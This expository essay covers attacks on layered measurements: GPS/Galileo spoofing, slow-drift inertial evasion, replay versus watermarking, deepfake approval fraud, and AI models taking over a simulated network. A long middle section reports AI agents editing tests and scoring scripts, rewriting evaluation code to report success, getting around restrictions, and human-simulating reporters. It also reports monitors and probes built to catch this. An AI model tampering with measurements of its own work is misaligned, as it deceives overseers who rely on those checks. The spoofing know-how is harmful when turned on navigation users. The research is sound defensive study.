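A satellite-navigation receiver finds its position from the arrival times of radio signals. Each satellite broadcasts its own position and the time of sending, and the receiver turns each delay into a distance. The receiver's clock is slightly wrong, which adds the same error to every distance. The measured distance to satellite i, called a pseudorange, is

Rᵢ = dᵢ + cδ

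where dᵢ is the true distance, c the speed of light and δ the clock error. Three coordinates and the clock error make four unknowns, so the receiver needs four satellites. With a fifth, it can check whether all the signals fit one position and one clock error.

A complete forgery passes this check. The attacker chooses a false position, calculates its distance from each satellite and transmits signals with matching delays. Anyone with the right equipment can imitate civilian GPS signals, because the codes are public and the signals carry no signature.

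In *On the Requirements for Successful GPS Spoofing Attacks* (2011), Tippenhauer, Pöpper and colleagues proposed using several receivers at known distances from one another, for example on the deck of a cargo ship. If an attacker sends all the forged signals from one antenna, a receiver 20 metres farther from that antenna than another gets every signal later by the same amount. An equal delay on every signal looks like a clock error, so both receivers calculate the same position although they are 20 metres apart.

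The attacker needs several antennas to make the receivers report different positions. In an example from Tippenhauer and colleagues, the attacker wants receivers at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to report (0, 0) and (0, 2), which are also 2 units apart. A satellite with a claimed position of (−2, 0) would be 2 units from the first false position and 2.83 from the second, so its signal must reach the first receiver earlier, by the time light takes to travel 0.83 units. For a satellite at (−2, 2), the distances are swapped, so its signal must reach the second receiver earlier by the same amount. These two signals need separate antennas because one must be sent from closer to the first receiver and the other from closer to the second.

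With two receivers, each of the attacker's antennas can be anywhere on a surface where the difference between its distances to the receivers is correct. A third receiver adds another surface, which restricts the antenna to the curve where the two surfaces meet. A fourth leaves at most two possible points, and a fifth at most one. If the forged signals preserve the receivers' formation and the receivers have the real satellites' positions, that one point is about as far away as the real satellite, roughly 20,000 kilometres.

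An attacker could aim a narrow beam at each receiver, but would have to get close to all of them. It is more practical to preserve the receivers' relative positions only approximately. *GNSS-WASP* (Tibaldo, Sathaye et al., 2025) does this with one transmitter for each satellite, placed a few kilometres away in roughly the satellite's direction. The attack shifts the computed position of every receiver in an area by nearly the same distance, and the attacker doesn't need to know where the receivers are. In the paper's experiments, the measured distance between two receivers a kilometre from the attack's reference point was off by an average of 0.97 metres, which is easy to mistake for ordinary receiver error.

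The nearby transmitters still produce slightly different arrival times than real satellites would. If a transmitter is d metres from the centre of a formation, a receiver q metres to the side, at right angles to the signal's path, is about q²/(2d) metres farther from the transmitter than the centre is. This extra distance is 20 centimetres for a drone 45 metres to the side and a transmitter 5 kilometres away, but less than a millimetre for a real satellite. The attacker can't remove these differences between drones by delaying a transmitter's signal, because the delay affects every drone equally.

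*Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (Park and Yoo, 2026) presents a test for this trace and simulates it on 16 drones in a formation 90 metres wide. In straight flight, the test detected GNSS-WASP in 13–60% of ten-second periods. While the formation turned, drones with precise receivers detected it in every period. Tibaldo and colleagues' countermeasure detected it in at most 5% of periods. Rearranging the transmitters to evade the new test reduced the trace by at most 1.8%. Moving them farther away works better, but doubling the formation's width quadruples the distance the attacker needs. Park and Yoo transmitted no real signals, and they assume that the attacker cannot alter the separate radio links the drones use to measure their spacing.

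A receiver with several antennas can also measure the direction of each signal, which exposes a forger who sends everything from one place. *Distributed Multi-Antenna GPS Spoofing Attack using Off-the-Shelf Devices* describes a spoofer made from hobbyist radios and Raspberry Pi computers that evaded this check and shifted receivers' reported positions to false locations with an average error of 30 metres. This suggests that defeating the check no longer takes specialist equipment, although the tests took place in a chamber that absorbs radio echoes, where spoofing is much easier than in a street.

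### Motion and slow drift

When an attack begins, the receiver has usually already locked on to genuine signals, and a sudden change of position would reveal the attack. Tippenhauer and colleagues tested how closely the false signals must match the genuine ones, using one commercial receiver and sending both sets of signals through a cable. The receiver switched reliably to the false signals if they were at least 2 decibels stronger, or about 1.6 times the power. For the switch to cause no interruption, their timing had to be accurate to within 75 nanoseconds, the time light takes to travel 22.5 metres. After a minute, the false position began to move away from the true one with an acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared.

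Inertial sensors can reveal false movement in a position reported by satellite. Accelerometers and gyroscopes measure a vehicle's acceleration and rotation without any outside signal, so a false satellite signal does not change their readings. If the satellite positions show the vehicle speeding up while the accelerometer shows steady motion, one of them is wrong. The forger also has to match the vehicle's turns, so when a car turns left, the false path must turn left at the same moment. In a city with a regular grid of streets, a false route parallel to the real one may be enough.

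The comparison needs a tolerance because inertial sensors have errors that accumulate. A constant error b in measured acceleration puts the calculated position wrong by ½bt² after t seconds. If b is 0.01 metres per second squared, the position is wrong by 18 metres after a minute and by 1,800 metres after ten. A forgery that accelerates at 0.5 metres per second squared moves the position 900 metres in the first minute, which is easy to detect. One that accelerates at 0.005 metres per second squared moves it 9 metres in a minute and 900 metres in ten, which is always half the error that the sensor itself could cause.

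Navigation software often makes a slow attack easier. It uses satellite positions to estimate and correct errors in the inertial sensors, so it can treat a gradual forgery as sensor error and adjust the inertial readings to match. *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025) cites recent attacks that use slowly varying signals to evade systems that closely combine satellite and inertial data. Better sensors slow the attacker down. In the example above, an accelerometer ten times as accurate would cut the movement an attacker could hide over ten minutes from 900 metres to 90, which could still put a ship on the wrong side of a channel marker.

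Some attackers can also interfere with the inertial sensors. Fang and colleagues note that sound at the right frequency makes the tiny moving parts of gyroscopes and accelerometers resonate, which changes their readings. To combine this with false satellite signals, an attacker would have to control both precisely and keep them matched to the vehicle's movements.

An extra channel makes deception harder only if it affects the result. Smartphones can estimate their position from Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and mobile networks as well as satellites, but Liu and Papadimitratos (2025) found in *Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services* that false satellite signals still deceive the phones.

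### Challenges that a recording cannot answer

Replaying recorded readings fails if genuine readings must depend on a random event that has only just happened. Active sensors such as radar and LiDAR can create this dependence because they measure reflections of their own signals. PyCRA, a method that Shoukry, Martin and colleagues published in 2015, switches the sensor's transmitter off at random moments. During these pauses, a sensor that isn't under attack receives only background noise, so PyCRA detects an attacker who keeps transmitting a false reflection.

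An attacker can watch for the pauses and stop transmitting too, but reacting takes time. If it takes one microsecond, a sensor that takes ten readings per microsecond will record about ten false ones during each pause. A sensor that takes one reading every ten microseconds will miss the false signal nine times in ten. Shin, Son and colleagues exploited this in *Sampling Race* (2016). They applied PyCRA's method to a medical device that counts drops of fluid, then bypassed it with a cheap microcontroller and a few simple components. The protection therefore depends on the sensor sampling faster than the attacker's equipment can react.

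The sensor could also vary the shape of its pulses at random, but an attacker may be able to copy them. Fang and colleagues describe an attack on radar in which a device stores each pulse and plays it back after an extra delay. The copy matches whatever shape the sensor used, and the attacker sets the reported distance by choosing the delay, with each extra microsecond adding 150 metres.

Random pulses still limit this attacker to adding delay. A device 50 metres away that needs a tenth of a microsecond to respond cannot make an object appear closer than 65 metres. If the pulses were predictable, the device could transmit before the real pulse arrived and place the object much nearer.

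Industrial controllers can use a similar challenge by sending a test signal, which exposes a replay because recorded readings do not respond to it. In *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* (2009), Mo and Sinopoli added the signal as small random changes to the controller's commands, a technique now known as watermarking.

Suppose random adjustments to a heater move a tank's temperature up or down by 0.1 degrees, and the thermometer has a typical error of 0.5 degrees. The effect is too small to see in a single reading. But the controller can average the deviations, counting each as positive if it matches the direction of the adjustment and negative if it doesn't. Genuine readings average 0.1 and replayed ones average 0. After 400 readings, the typical error of the average is 0.5/√400, or 0.025, so the two averages are four typical errors apart. An alarm threshold of 0.05 would then give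 about 2% false alarms and miss about 2% of replays.

Adjustments twice as large would need only 100 readings, but would disturb the process more. The disturbance is permanent, whether or not anyone attacks the plant.

An attacker who alters the live measurements, as Smith's does, can let the response to a watermark or any other test signal through and stay hidden. The location of the check also matters. Stuxnet ran inside the controllers at Natanz, so it could have tampered with any watermark that those controllers both generated and checked.

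### Signing the satellites' messages

A satellite-navigation receiver only receives signals, so it can't challenge the satellites, but the satellites can sign what they send. Galileo, the European Union's satellite system, does this with Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) says the service became operational on 24 July 2025. Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the EU must have a tachograph, the device that records driving times, with OSNMA. The centre says OSNMA lets receivers identify navigation data that fails authentication but does not prevent spoofing.

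In OSNMA, a satellite broadcasts its message with a short code, calculated from the message and a secret key, and publishes the key later. The receiver then uses the key to recalculate the code and check the message. Once a key is public, anyone can use it to produce valid codes, so the receiver must reject messages whose keys were already public when they arrived. This requires knowing the time, so the receiver compares the time in the Galileo signal with its own clock and typically allows a difference of up to 30 seconds.

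In *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) defeated a consistency check between a receiver's clock and the time in Galileo signals by making both agree on the wrong time. A commercial receiver made by Septentrio got the time from public internet servers. The researchers altered the servers' replies and replayed Galileo signals about 150 seconds old. The receiver measured a difference of 0.061 seconds between its two time sources and accepted the signals as authentic. It rejected the old signals when the researchers replayed them without changing the clock. A u-blox receiver accepted signals more than two days old after the researchers changed its clock through the connected computer or with false time commands.

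Wang and colleagues also forged signals for places they chose. They took keys that Galileo had already published, used them to calculate valid codes for false messages, and set the u-blox receiver's clock back to the time when those keys were still secret. The receiver accepted all four false locations they tried. Some receivers compare Galileo signals on two frequencies, so they forged both and tested them on software receivers. The average positions from the two frequencies were 0.82 metres apart.

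The attack requires access to the receiver's source of time, and with the equipment in these tests it worked consistently only within four metres. Stronger transmitters would extend the range. Because the attack sets the clock back, a receiver could reject implausible backward jumps. Wang and colleagues recommend this check and authenticated internet time, which would stop the attacker from altering the time servers' replies.

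A secure clock does not prevent every attack, because OSNMA signs the message, but a receiver's position also depends on when the signal arrives. *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (2026), which presents a simulator for Galileo's next security service, describes attackers who keep the genuine message but change the signal's timing. The message passes authentication, but the receiver calculates a false position.

The new Signal Authentication Service encrypts the code that receivers use to measure arrival times. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025) explains that receivers will download pieces of this code in advance, encrypted with OSNMA keys that the satellites have not yet published. Receivers can decrypt the pieces and compare them with the signal only after the keys are published, so an ordinary receiver doesn't have to store a long-term secret. Five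 satellites broadcast the encrypted signal for two hours on 16 September 2026, and receivers in Norway and the Netherlands used it to find their positions. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* calls this the first such fix in the real world. Validation is due in 2027, before the service becomes operational.

### Genuine signals and false scenes

Encryption stops an attacker from inventing a signal but not from relaying one. In meaconing, which ESA's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* lists alongside jamming and spoofing, the attacker captures real satellite signals and rebroadcasts them elsewhere. A receiver that accepts them calculates the position of the antenna that captured them. Relaying delays every signal by the same amount, so the delay looks like a clock error.

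Tippenhauer and colleagues show that an attacker can choose the false position computed by a receiver using encrypted military GPS, without knowing the secret codes. The attacker separates the satellites' signals with directional antennas and delays each by a different amount. But the attacker can only delay signals, not send them early, so the receiver's clock often has to fall behind. A receiver with an accurate independent clock could notice this lag. Relaying signals over 3 kilometres delays them by at least 10 microseconds, which a clock accurate to one microsecond would reveal. The attacker can counter this by staying close to the receiver or shifting its clock gradually.

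Signing a sensor's output has a similar limit. In sensor attestation, a protected chip signs each reading and may also certify which software the sensor is running. This stops an attacker from altering readings on the way to the system that uses them, but not from changing what the sensor measures. For example, if an attacker puts a high-quality screen in front of a camera, the chip will still sign the image of the false scene.

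Tippenhauer and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of a cargo truck. Its GPS unit sits in a tamper-proof case and sends cryptographically authenticated reports to a monitoring centre. A thief follows the truck and transmits false GPS signals. The unit works correctly and signs every report, so the centre sees the truck on its planned route while the thief drives it somewhere else.

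Cars that exchange safety messages by radio also face this problem. In North America, each car signs messages about its position, speed and braking, and other cars check the signature before acting. Medam (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles*, points out that the signature proves only that an enrolled device sent the message, so a compromised car with valid credentials can keep reporting an emergency stop that never happened. Medam proposes comparing such messages with the receiving car's own camera, radar and LiDAR, but this has not yet been tested experimentally. The source checks in PIPES likewise don't detect a false claim from an entitled source.

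Signatures still force an attacker who could otherwise forge any reading remotely to steal a key, compromise the sensor or stage a scene in front of it. Staging becomes much harder when several signed sensors view the same place from different angles, because one screen or one relayed signal will not produce consistent readings on all of them.

### The cheapest way in

These obstacles multiply the attacker's work only if the attacker has to overcome each one separately. A single shared weakness can cancel the benefit of having several channels, as in common-cause failures. For example, the attacker needs only one administrator's password if it gives access to every channel.

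An attacker can avoid the physical obstacles by compromising the computer that collects the sensor reports. An attacker outside a ship with five satellite receivers may need a transmitter for each satellite and still leave a trace in the signals' arrival times. With control of the computer that collects the receivers' reports, the attacker can write five matching positions directly. Signing each report inside the receiver would prevent this, unless the same computer also held the signing keys.

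AI may be making it easier to falsify readings by taking over a shared computer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on simulated company networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models completed the hardest of these, gaining administrative control of the Windows systems in the company's research division. The network has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

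The models worked without human help and built some of their own tools. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several other advantages. The network had automated protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. Some Windows protections were off because they did not work well in the simulation. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks.

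A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. They still had no passwords, but they could make their connections appear to come from inside the network and so reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

The test is evidence about how hard it is to reach a shared administrator account, but not about how hard it is to place transmitters or aim lasers. It did not involve sensors, and the models did not have to keep several channels consistent. A system that sends all the readings from physically separate sensors through one company network would gain less from the separation as such accounts become easier to reach.

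Peter Haigh, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He also expects models that anyone can download to reach similar ability during 2027. An attacker using one of those models would not need to get past a provider's safeguards and monitoring.

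## AI systems that could tamper with every measurement of their own work

An AI system may already control the channels people use to judge its work. A coding agent, for example, can often edit the tests used to check its code. Such a system can tamper with the evidence without breaking in from outside, and it may have more information about what it did than anyone checking it.

### The diamond in the vault

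*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, presents the problem as a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. People don't know how to operate the machinery well enough, so they leave it to the AI and judge the results by camera.

The system's predictor uses the camera's view so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate some of these predicted videos, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. The system then searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video the second model rates highest.

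Many of the sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might stop the thief, while another might let the thief escape and leave a fake diamond on the pedestal. Both produce the same video and get the same rating, so the search will select the fake if it produces that video more reliably than stopping the thief does.

Extra sensors make measurements harder to fake. Suppose the best honest plan saves the diamond 90% of the time, and the best dishonest plan deceives any one camera 95% of the time. With one camera, the dishonest plan is more likely to earn a good rating. With three cameras that it must deceive independently, its chance of deceiving all of them falls to about 86%, so a search for the plan most likely to earn a good rating chooses the honest one. But a more capable system that deceives each camera 99% of the time would still do better by cheating, even against ten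 cameras.

Adding cameras doesn't change the system's goal of getting a good rating. Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to set up many independent sensors, but they don't want to rely on them, because people would have to keep adding sensors to stay ahead of a system that is searching for ways to fool them.

### A reporter that says what people would believe

Someone who sees only the sensor readings cannot detect a perfect forgery. But to predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, the predictor must somehow represent the trick that makes this happen. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge, and the problem of training a model to report it "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. A truthful report would give people a channel whose reading changes when the diamond is gone.

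The simplest approach is to add a reporter, a part of the model that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on easy cases where they are sure of the answer, including clumsy attempts at tampering, and hope it will answer honestly in harder cases.

Two different reporters would pass this training. The "direct translator" puts the predictor's internal information into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and outputs that. Their answers differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool people.

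Mistakes in the training labels favour the human simulator. If people label 1,000 cases and get three wrong, a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and a perfect direct translator matches 997.

Christiano and colleagues tried to fix this with better training data and looked for a way each fix could fail. In one version, a person operates the vault, stages tampering that other people would miss, and supplies the true answers. This rules out a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. AI assistants could teach people more tricks, but the predictor might still learn facts that would take far more computing power to explain to anyone. People could instead adopt the predictor's own model of the world, but that model might contain nothing they would recognise as a diamond.

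They conclude that better data will not be enough, and that training must also favour the direct translator in some other way. They reject a proposal if it fails in even one plausible case, so their work does not show that ordinary training would usually produce a human simulator.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalised the argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They define an honest answer as the one the system considers most probable, and they consider systems that do as well as possible on their training objective. If the evaluators make mistakes that a system can learn to predict, every such system simulates the evaluators. If the evaluators make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training that judges only behaviour may still produce a system that simulates them.

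The second result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a guarantee of honesty, but does not show how likely a dishonest system is. It also does not rule out methods that examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

### The 2023 benchmark

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) made part of the problem testable. It defines measurement tampering as an AI system manipulating several measurements so that it appears to have achieved a good outcome when it has not. The paper introduces four datasets, in which each example combines a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer that the detector doesn't see during training.

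| Dataset | Question | Measurements | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still there after a short program runs? | Shine, hardness and printed contents of the vault | 25,000 in each of eight versions |
| Generated stories | Does a fictional AI reach its profit target? | The bank's website, a call to the bank and transaction records | 3,825 |
| Text properties | Does a text meet a given condition? | Three features of a rewritten version | 5,313 |
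| Function correctness | Is a program correct? | Results of 5 to 10 tests | 113,560 |

In the first dataset, the vault is a Python list. One program removes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard. It also rewrites the vault's code so that the shine reading is always 5 and the printed contents always include a diamond. All three measurements (hardness, shine and printed contents) then indicate that the diamond is still there.

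Each dataset has a trusted part, made of simple examples in which the measurements are always right, and an untrusted part, in which some are false. The detectors start from a language model trained to predict the measurements from the text. The method that worked best on most of the datasets uses examples of failed tampering. If two measurements indicate a diamond and the third does not, something has probably interfered with them. Roger and colleagues train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to distinguish these inconsistent examples from trusted ones. They then apply it to examples in which all the measurements agree, hoping that successful tampering looks similar inside the model.

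The method needs several measurements per outcome because a single yes or no can't be inconsistent with itself. The limit on detecting perfect forgeries does not apply, because the detector also has access to the program or story that produced the readings.

Roger and colleagues scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random genuine success as more genuine than a random fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. On the diamond dataset, the probe for failed tampering scored 0.93, a probe for anything unlike the trusted examples scored 0.91, and a third method scored 0.89. With a threshold meant to let through 5% of the fakes, the two probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%.

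The other datasets were harder. On the stories, the probe for failed tampering again did best but was far from perfect, while a probe trained on the true answers was nearly perfect. On the text dataset, the failed-tampering probe also beat the simple baselines but fell well short of a probe trained on the true answers. On function correctness, none of the new methods beat the simplest baselines. Roger and colleagues point out that failed tampering leaves no clear trace in these last two datasets. For example, a program that passes four tests out of five may just contain an ordinary bug.

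Their paper gives conflicting accounts of how close the diamond detectors came to matching a probe trained on the true answers. The accompanying blog post, *Benchmarks for Measurement Tampering Detection*, says more cautiously that no method came close.

The models were small even for 2023, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The researchers also generated the tampering themselves, so no AI system was trying to get past the detectors. A reviewer of the blog post objected more broadly that people cannot build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks they want AI to do. Roger and colleagues' own examples suggest which tasks this objection applies to. People can check whether a power plant generates electricity or merely buys it, but they may be unable to judge unfinished research until someone has solved the whole problem.

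### Reading a model's knowledge since then

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) uses the benchmark to test a method suited to the choice between translator and simulator. The method trains several classifiers that agree on the trusted examples but must disagree confidently on some of the new ones. Ideally, one classifier learns whether the diamond is there and another learns whether the sensors show it. A few examples with known answers can then reveal which is which. The method performed competitively on the benchmark without using the untrusted measurements, but someone still has to determine the correct answers for those few examples.

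Other researchers look for unusual activity inside the model. For *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose trained models to answer correctly when certain names appeared in a question and to use a faulty rule when other names did. They trained detectors on easy questions that the models had answered correctly, then tested whether the detectors could spot the faulty rule on hard questions. The detectors worked well on some tasks, especially arithmetic, but none worked across all models and tasks. On the non-arithmetic tasks, average detection scores for Llama 3.1 were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance.

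The best recent figures come from a coding agent that tampers with its tests. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Their monitor combines the model's internal activity as it writes with features of the finished files, and it scored 0.997 on the same kind of scale.

They also found that monitors detect cheating better when trained on failed attempts as well as successful ones, as Roger and colleagues had expected. On problems where the agent could edit the tests, monitors trained only on successful cheating scored between 0.133 and 0.650 at recognising attempts, often worse than chance. Monitors trained on all attempts scored between 0.962 and 0.998.

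This is good evidence that a monitor can recognise cheating that someone could already see. Another language model labelled the attempts after comparing the original and final tests, and 98.2% of the cheating attempts on these problems changed the tests. The result is much weaker evidence about tampering that nobody could identify from the files.

Probes may depend heavily on visible clues in the text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for detecting biased answers, flattery and deliberate underperformance. Removing the text that revealed the behaviour, such as instructions or written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38.

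Getting a model to report the information it holds is a separate problem. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), researchers altered the answers of 19 models as they were being written. The models' internal probabilities showed in every case that the text had become more surprising, yet almost none reported interference. Those that mentioned something odd usually attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question.

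Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, had more success with models trained to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies that suited a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective techniques supplied the opening words of a reply and let the model continue, which often revealed the secret without access to the model's internal activity. But the researchers had planted the secrets, so they knew there was something to find.

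Research published by UK AISI found that many models trained to lie for tests of lie detectors could not be shown to believe the opposite of what they said. A detector that flags nothing in such a model may be right, because the model may not be lying. The researchers therefore built 13 new test models and used the models' written reasoning to verify their hidden beliefs.

### Whether present systems would tamper with everything

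Forging every measurement in a set of separate ones takes more ability than editing one file, and may also require a motive that current systems lack. None of the studies discussed here found a system doing this outside a constructed example.

Most shortcuts that agents take are simpler than tampering with every measurement. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) audited 494 runs on a set of science tasks and found shortcuts in 331. GPT-5.5 and Kimi-k2.6 mostly copied solutions from the papers the tasks were based on, and agents interfered with the evaluation in only a small share of runs. This supports the objection, though an agent that can look up the answer has little reason to forge a score.

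Agents may also interfere with measurement for ordinary reasons. *Evaluating Frontier-Model Agent Skills with Open-Weight Models in a Science Gateway* (2026) describes agents that got around an experimental restriction, apparently to get on with their tasks rather than to raise their scores. In doing so, they changed the conditions under which the researchers were measuring them.

Tampering with a single measurement takes very little ability. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) asked agents to improve a machine-learning model's score and left the scoring script where the agents could edit it. The agents changed the scoring in half of the runs without being told to. One of the two models tested was TinyLlama, which is small by current standards.

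The rate was the same for both models, and the runs were split equally between two agent designs, so the design may have mattered more than the model. An edit to the script doesn't prove an intention to cheat. When the researchers calculated the score with a clean copy of the script outside the agents' reach, the edits no longer affected it. Scoring this way raised the median running time by 25–31%.

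Larger agents have also tampered with their evaluations. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites a 2025 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which describes agents that rewrote evaluation code to report success regardless of how they had performed.

Ordinary training can give a model an incentive to tamper with measurements, even if the model has no wish to deceive. When Jiang and colleagues rewarded their model for passing tests and did not penalise cheating, 82–91% of its passing solutions were cheats. A strong penalty based on their monitor cut this to 1–5%.

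The objection that models lack the ability to tamper with every measurement is also weaker than it was in 2023, when Roger and colleagues thought it very unlikely that the models of the time would try to predict how people would test them. OpenAI's newest models have since taken control of a well-defended simulated company network, and that kind of access could let a model reach many records at once. They were following the test's instructions, so the result isn't evidence about motive.

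Studies of real agents would also miss an agent that forged every measurement. Atinafu and Cohen could measure tampering because they kept a clean copy of the scoring script, and Jiang and colleagues could because they had hidden tests that the agent could not edit. An agent that had also forged the results of these checks would have looked like one that had done the work. The studies can therefore show that partial tampering is common in some settings, but not how often complete tampering happens.

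## Human verification of high-value actions

Many organisations require a person's approval for high-value actions that are hard or impossible to undo, such as a large payment, a deletion or a weapons launch. A person can ask questions and notice things that a program would miss. But a person who sees only what an attacker supplies is deceived along with the sensors, and so are ten people looking at the same false screen. Human approval protects against a coordinated attack only if at least one approver uses an independent path, meaning a way to check the facts that avoids every component the attacker controls.

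### A video call without real colleagues

In January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK, inviting the employee to a video conference about confidential transactions. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee was suspicious at first, but then saw several people on the call who looked and sounded like colleagues. These people were fake, but according to the police account in RTHK (2024), from Hong Kong's public broadcaster, the employee went ahead because they looked lifelike. The employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to five local bank accounts.

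The fraudsters also used WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls to make the request more credible, according to The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*. These looked like separate sources, but the fraudsters had set up all of them. Everyone who seemed to confirm the request reached the employee through the fraudsters' own invitation, which was the component the sources shared.

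The independent path was a call to head office using contact details that the company already had. The employee contacted head office only after making the transfers, and Dezeen reports that this contact exposed the fraud. Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, says in the World Economic Forum's *This engineering firm was hit by a deepfake fraud* that the attackers compromised none of the company's systems. An earlier call through the company directory would therefore probably have reached the real finance chief.

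The forgery was also fairly crude. According to *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, the Hong Kong government's written reply to a legislator, the conference was a recording made from public video and audio clips. The false finance chief gave instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext and continued by instant message. Like the recording that Stuxnet replayed at Natanz, this one could not respond, so a single question might have exposed it. But a police inspector told The Standard that employees tend not to interrupt their superiors.

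The Hong Kong police advise asking a suspicious caller to turn their head, testing them with questions, and verifying any request for money by phone. Questions have become a weaker test since 2024. Specialists in ITPro's *Deepfake voice calls are taking off, here’s what to do* describe software that clones a voice live, so the attacker can answer whatever the victim asks.

Asking a question about something private can still work. CIOL's *AI Becomes A Weapon as Cyberattacks Jump 18% Globally In 2025* reports that a Ferrari executive received a call from a convincing imitation of the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, and ended it after asking something that only Vigna would know. The executive's memory was an honest channel, so a person is not always deceived along with the other channels. What they already know may conflict with the forgery. The Arup employee's initial suspicion may have come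 from such a conflict, but the faces on the call outweighed it.

### How well people recognise synthetic voices and faces

An approver may be unable to spot the forgery directly. The World Economic Forum's *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive* (2025) puts people's success at identifying deepfakes at 55–60%, where guessing would give 50%. Diel and colleagues' *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (2024) combined the results of 56 papers with about 86,000 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5%, with 62% for audio, 57% for video and 53% for images. Given the uncertainty in these estimates, none of them was clearly better than guessing. Training, feedback and help from software raised average accuracy to about 65%.

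Voice cloning is the most relevant technique for payment fraud because it imitates a particular person. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), Lavan and colleagues played recordings of real voices and AI clones and asked listeners which were human. Listeners judged 62% of the real voices and 58% of the clones to be human, which is only slightly better than guessing, since guessing would give equal rates on average.

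These figures show that an approver's impression of a voice is weak evidence that it is real. If a listener accepts a voice as human, the odds that it is real rise by a factor of 62/58, or about 1.07. A call initially judged equally likely to be real or fake would then have about a 52% chance of being real. If ten listeners made independent judgements and all accepted the voice, the chance would rise only to about 66%. But judgements of the same call are not independent, because whatever makes a clone convincing to one listener will usually convince the others.

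Recognising who is speaking is no safer. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid played participants pairs of recordings and asked whether both came from the same person. Participants judged a real voice and its clone to be the same person about 80% of the time. When asked directly whether a voice was AI-generated, they correctly identified clones about 60% of the time.

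An older experiment with photographs tested whether training helps. In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (2022), Nightingale and Farid asked 315 people to classify 128 faces each as real or synthetic, and the participants were right 48.2% of the time. Another 219 people learned what to look for and received feedback after each answer, which raised accuracy to 59%.

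Participants in such experiments mostly judge strangers, and colleagues who have worked together for years may do better. But experiments warn participants that some items are false, which an employee seldom knows. The fakes in published studies are also older than those attackers can make now.

Attempts to deceive employees with deepfake calls are common. *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* (Help Net Security, 2026) cites a Gartner survey in which 41% of chief information security officers reported at least one deepfake incident on an employee's audio call in the previous year, and 36% reported one on a video call. The survey does not show how many of these incidents led to a loss, and it misses deepfakes that nobody noticed.

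### Several signers and one interface

Requiring several approvers protects against one who is careless or dishonest. The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit protected a cold wallet, a store of funds whose keys stay off the internet, this way. A program on the Ethereum blockchain controlled the wallet and released funds only if enough authorised people signed. The minimum was three, according to NCC Group's *In-depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack*.

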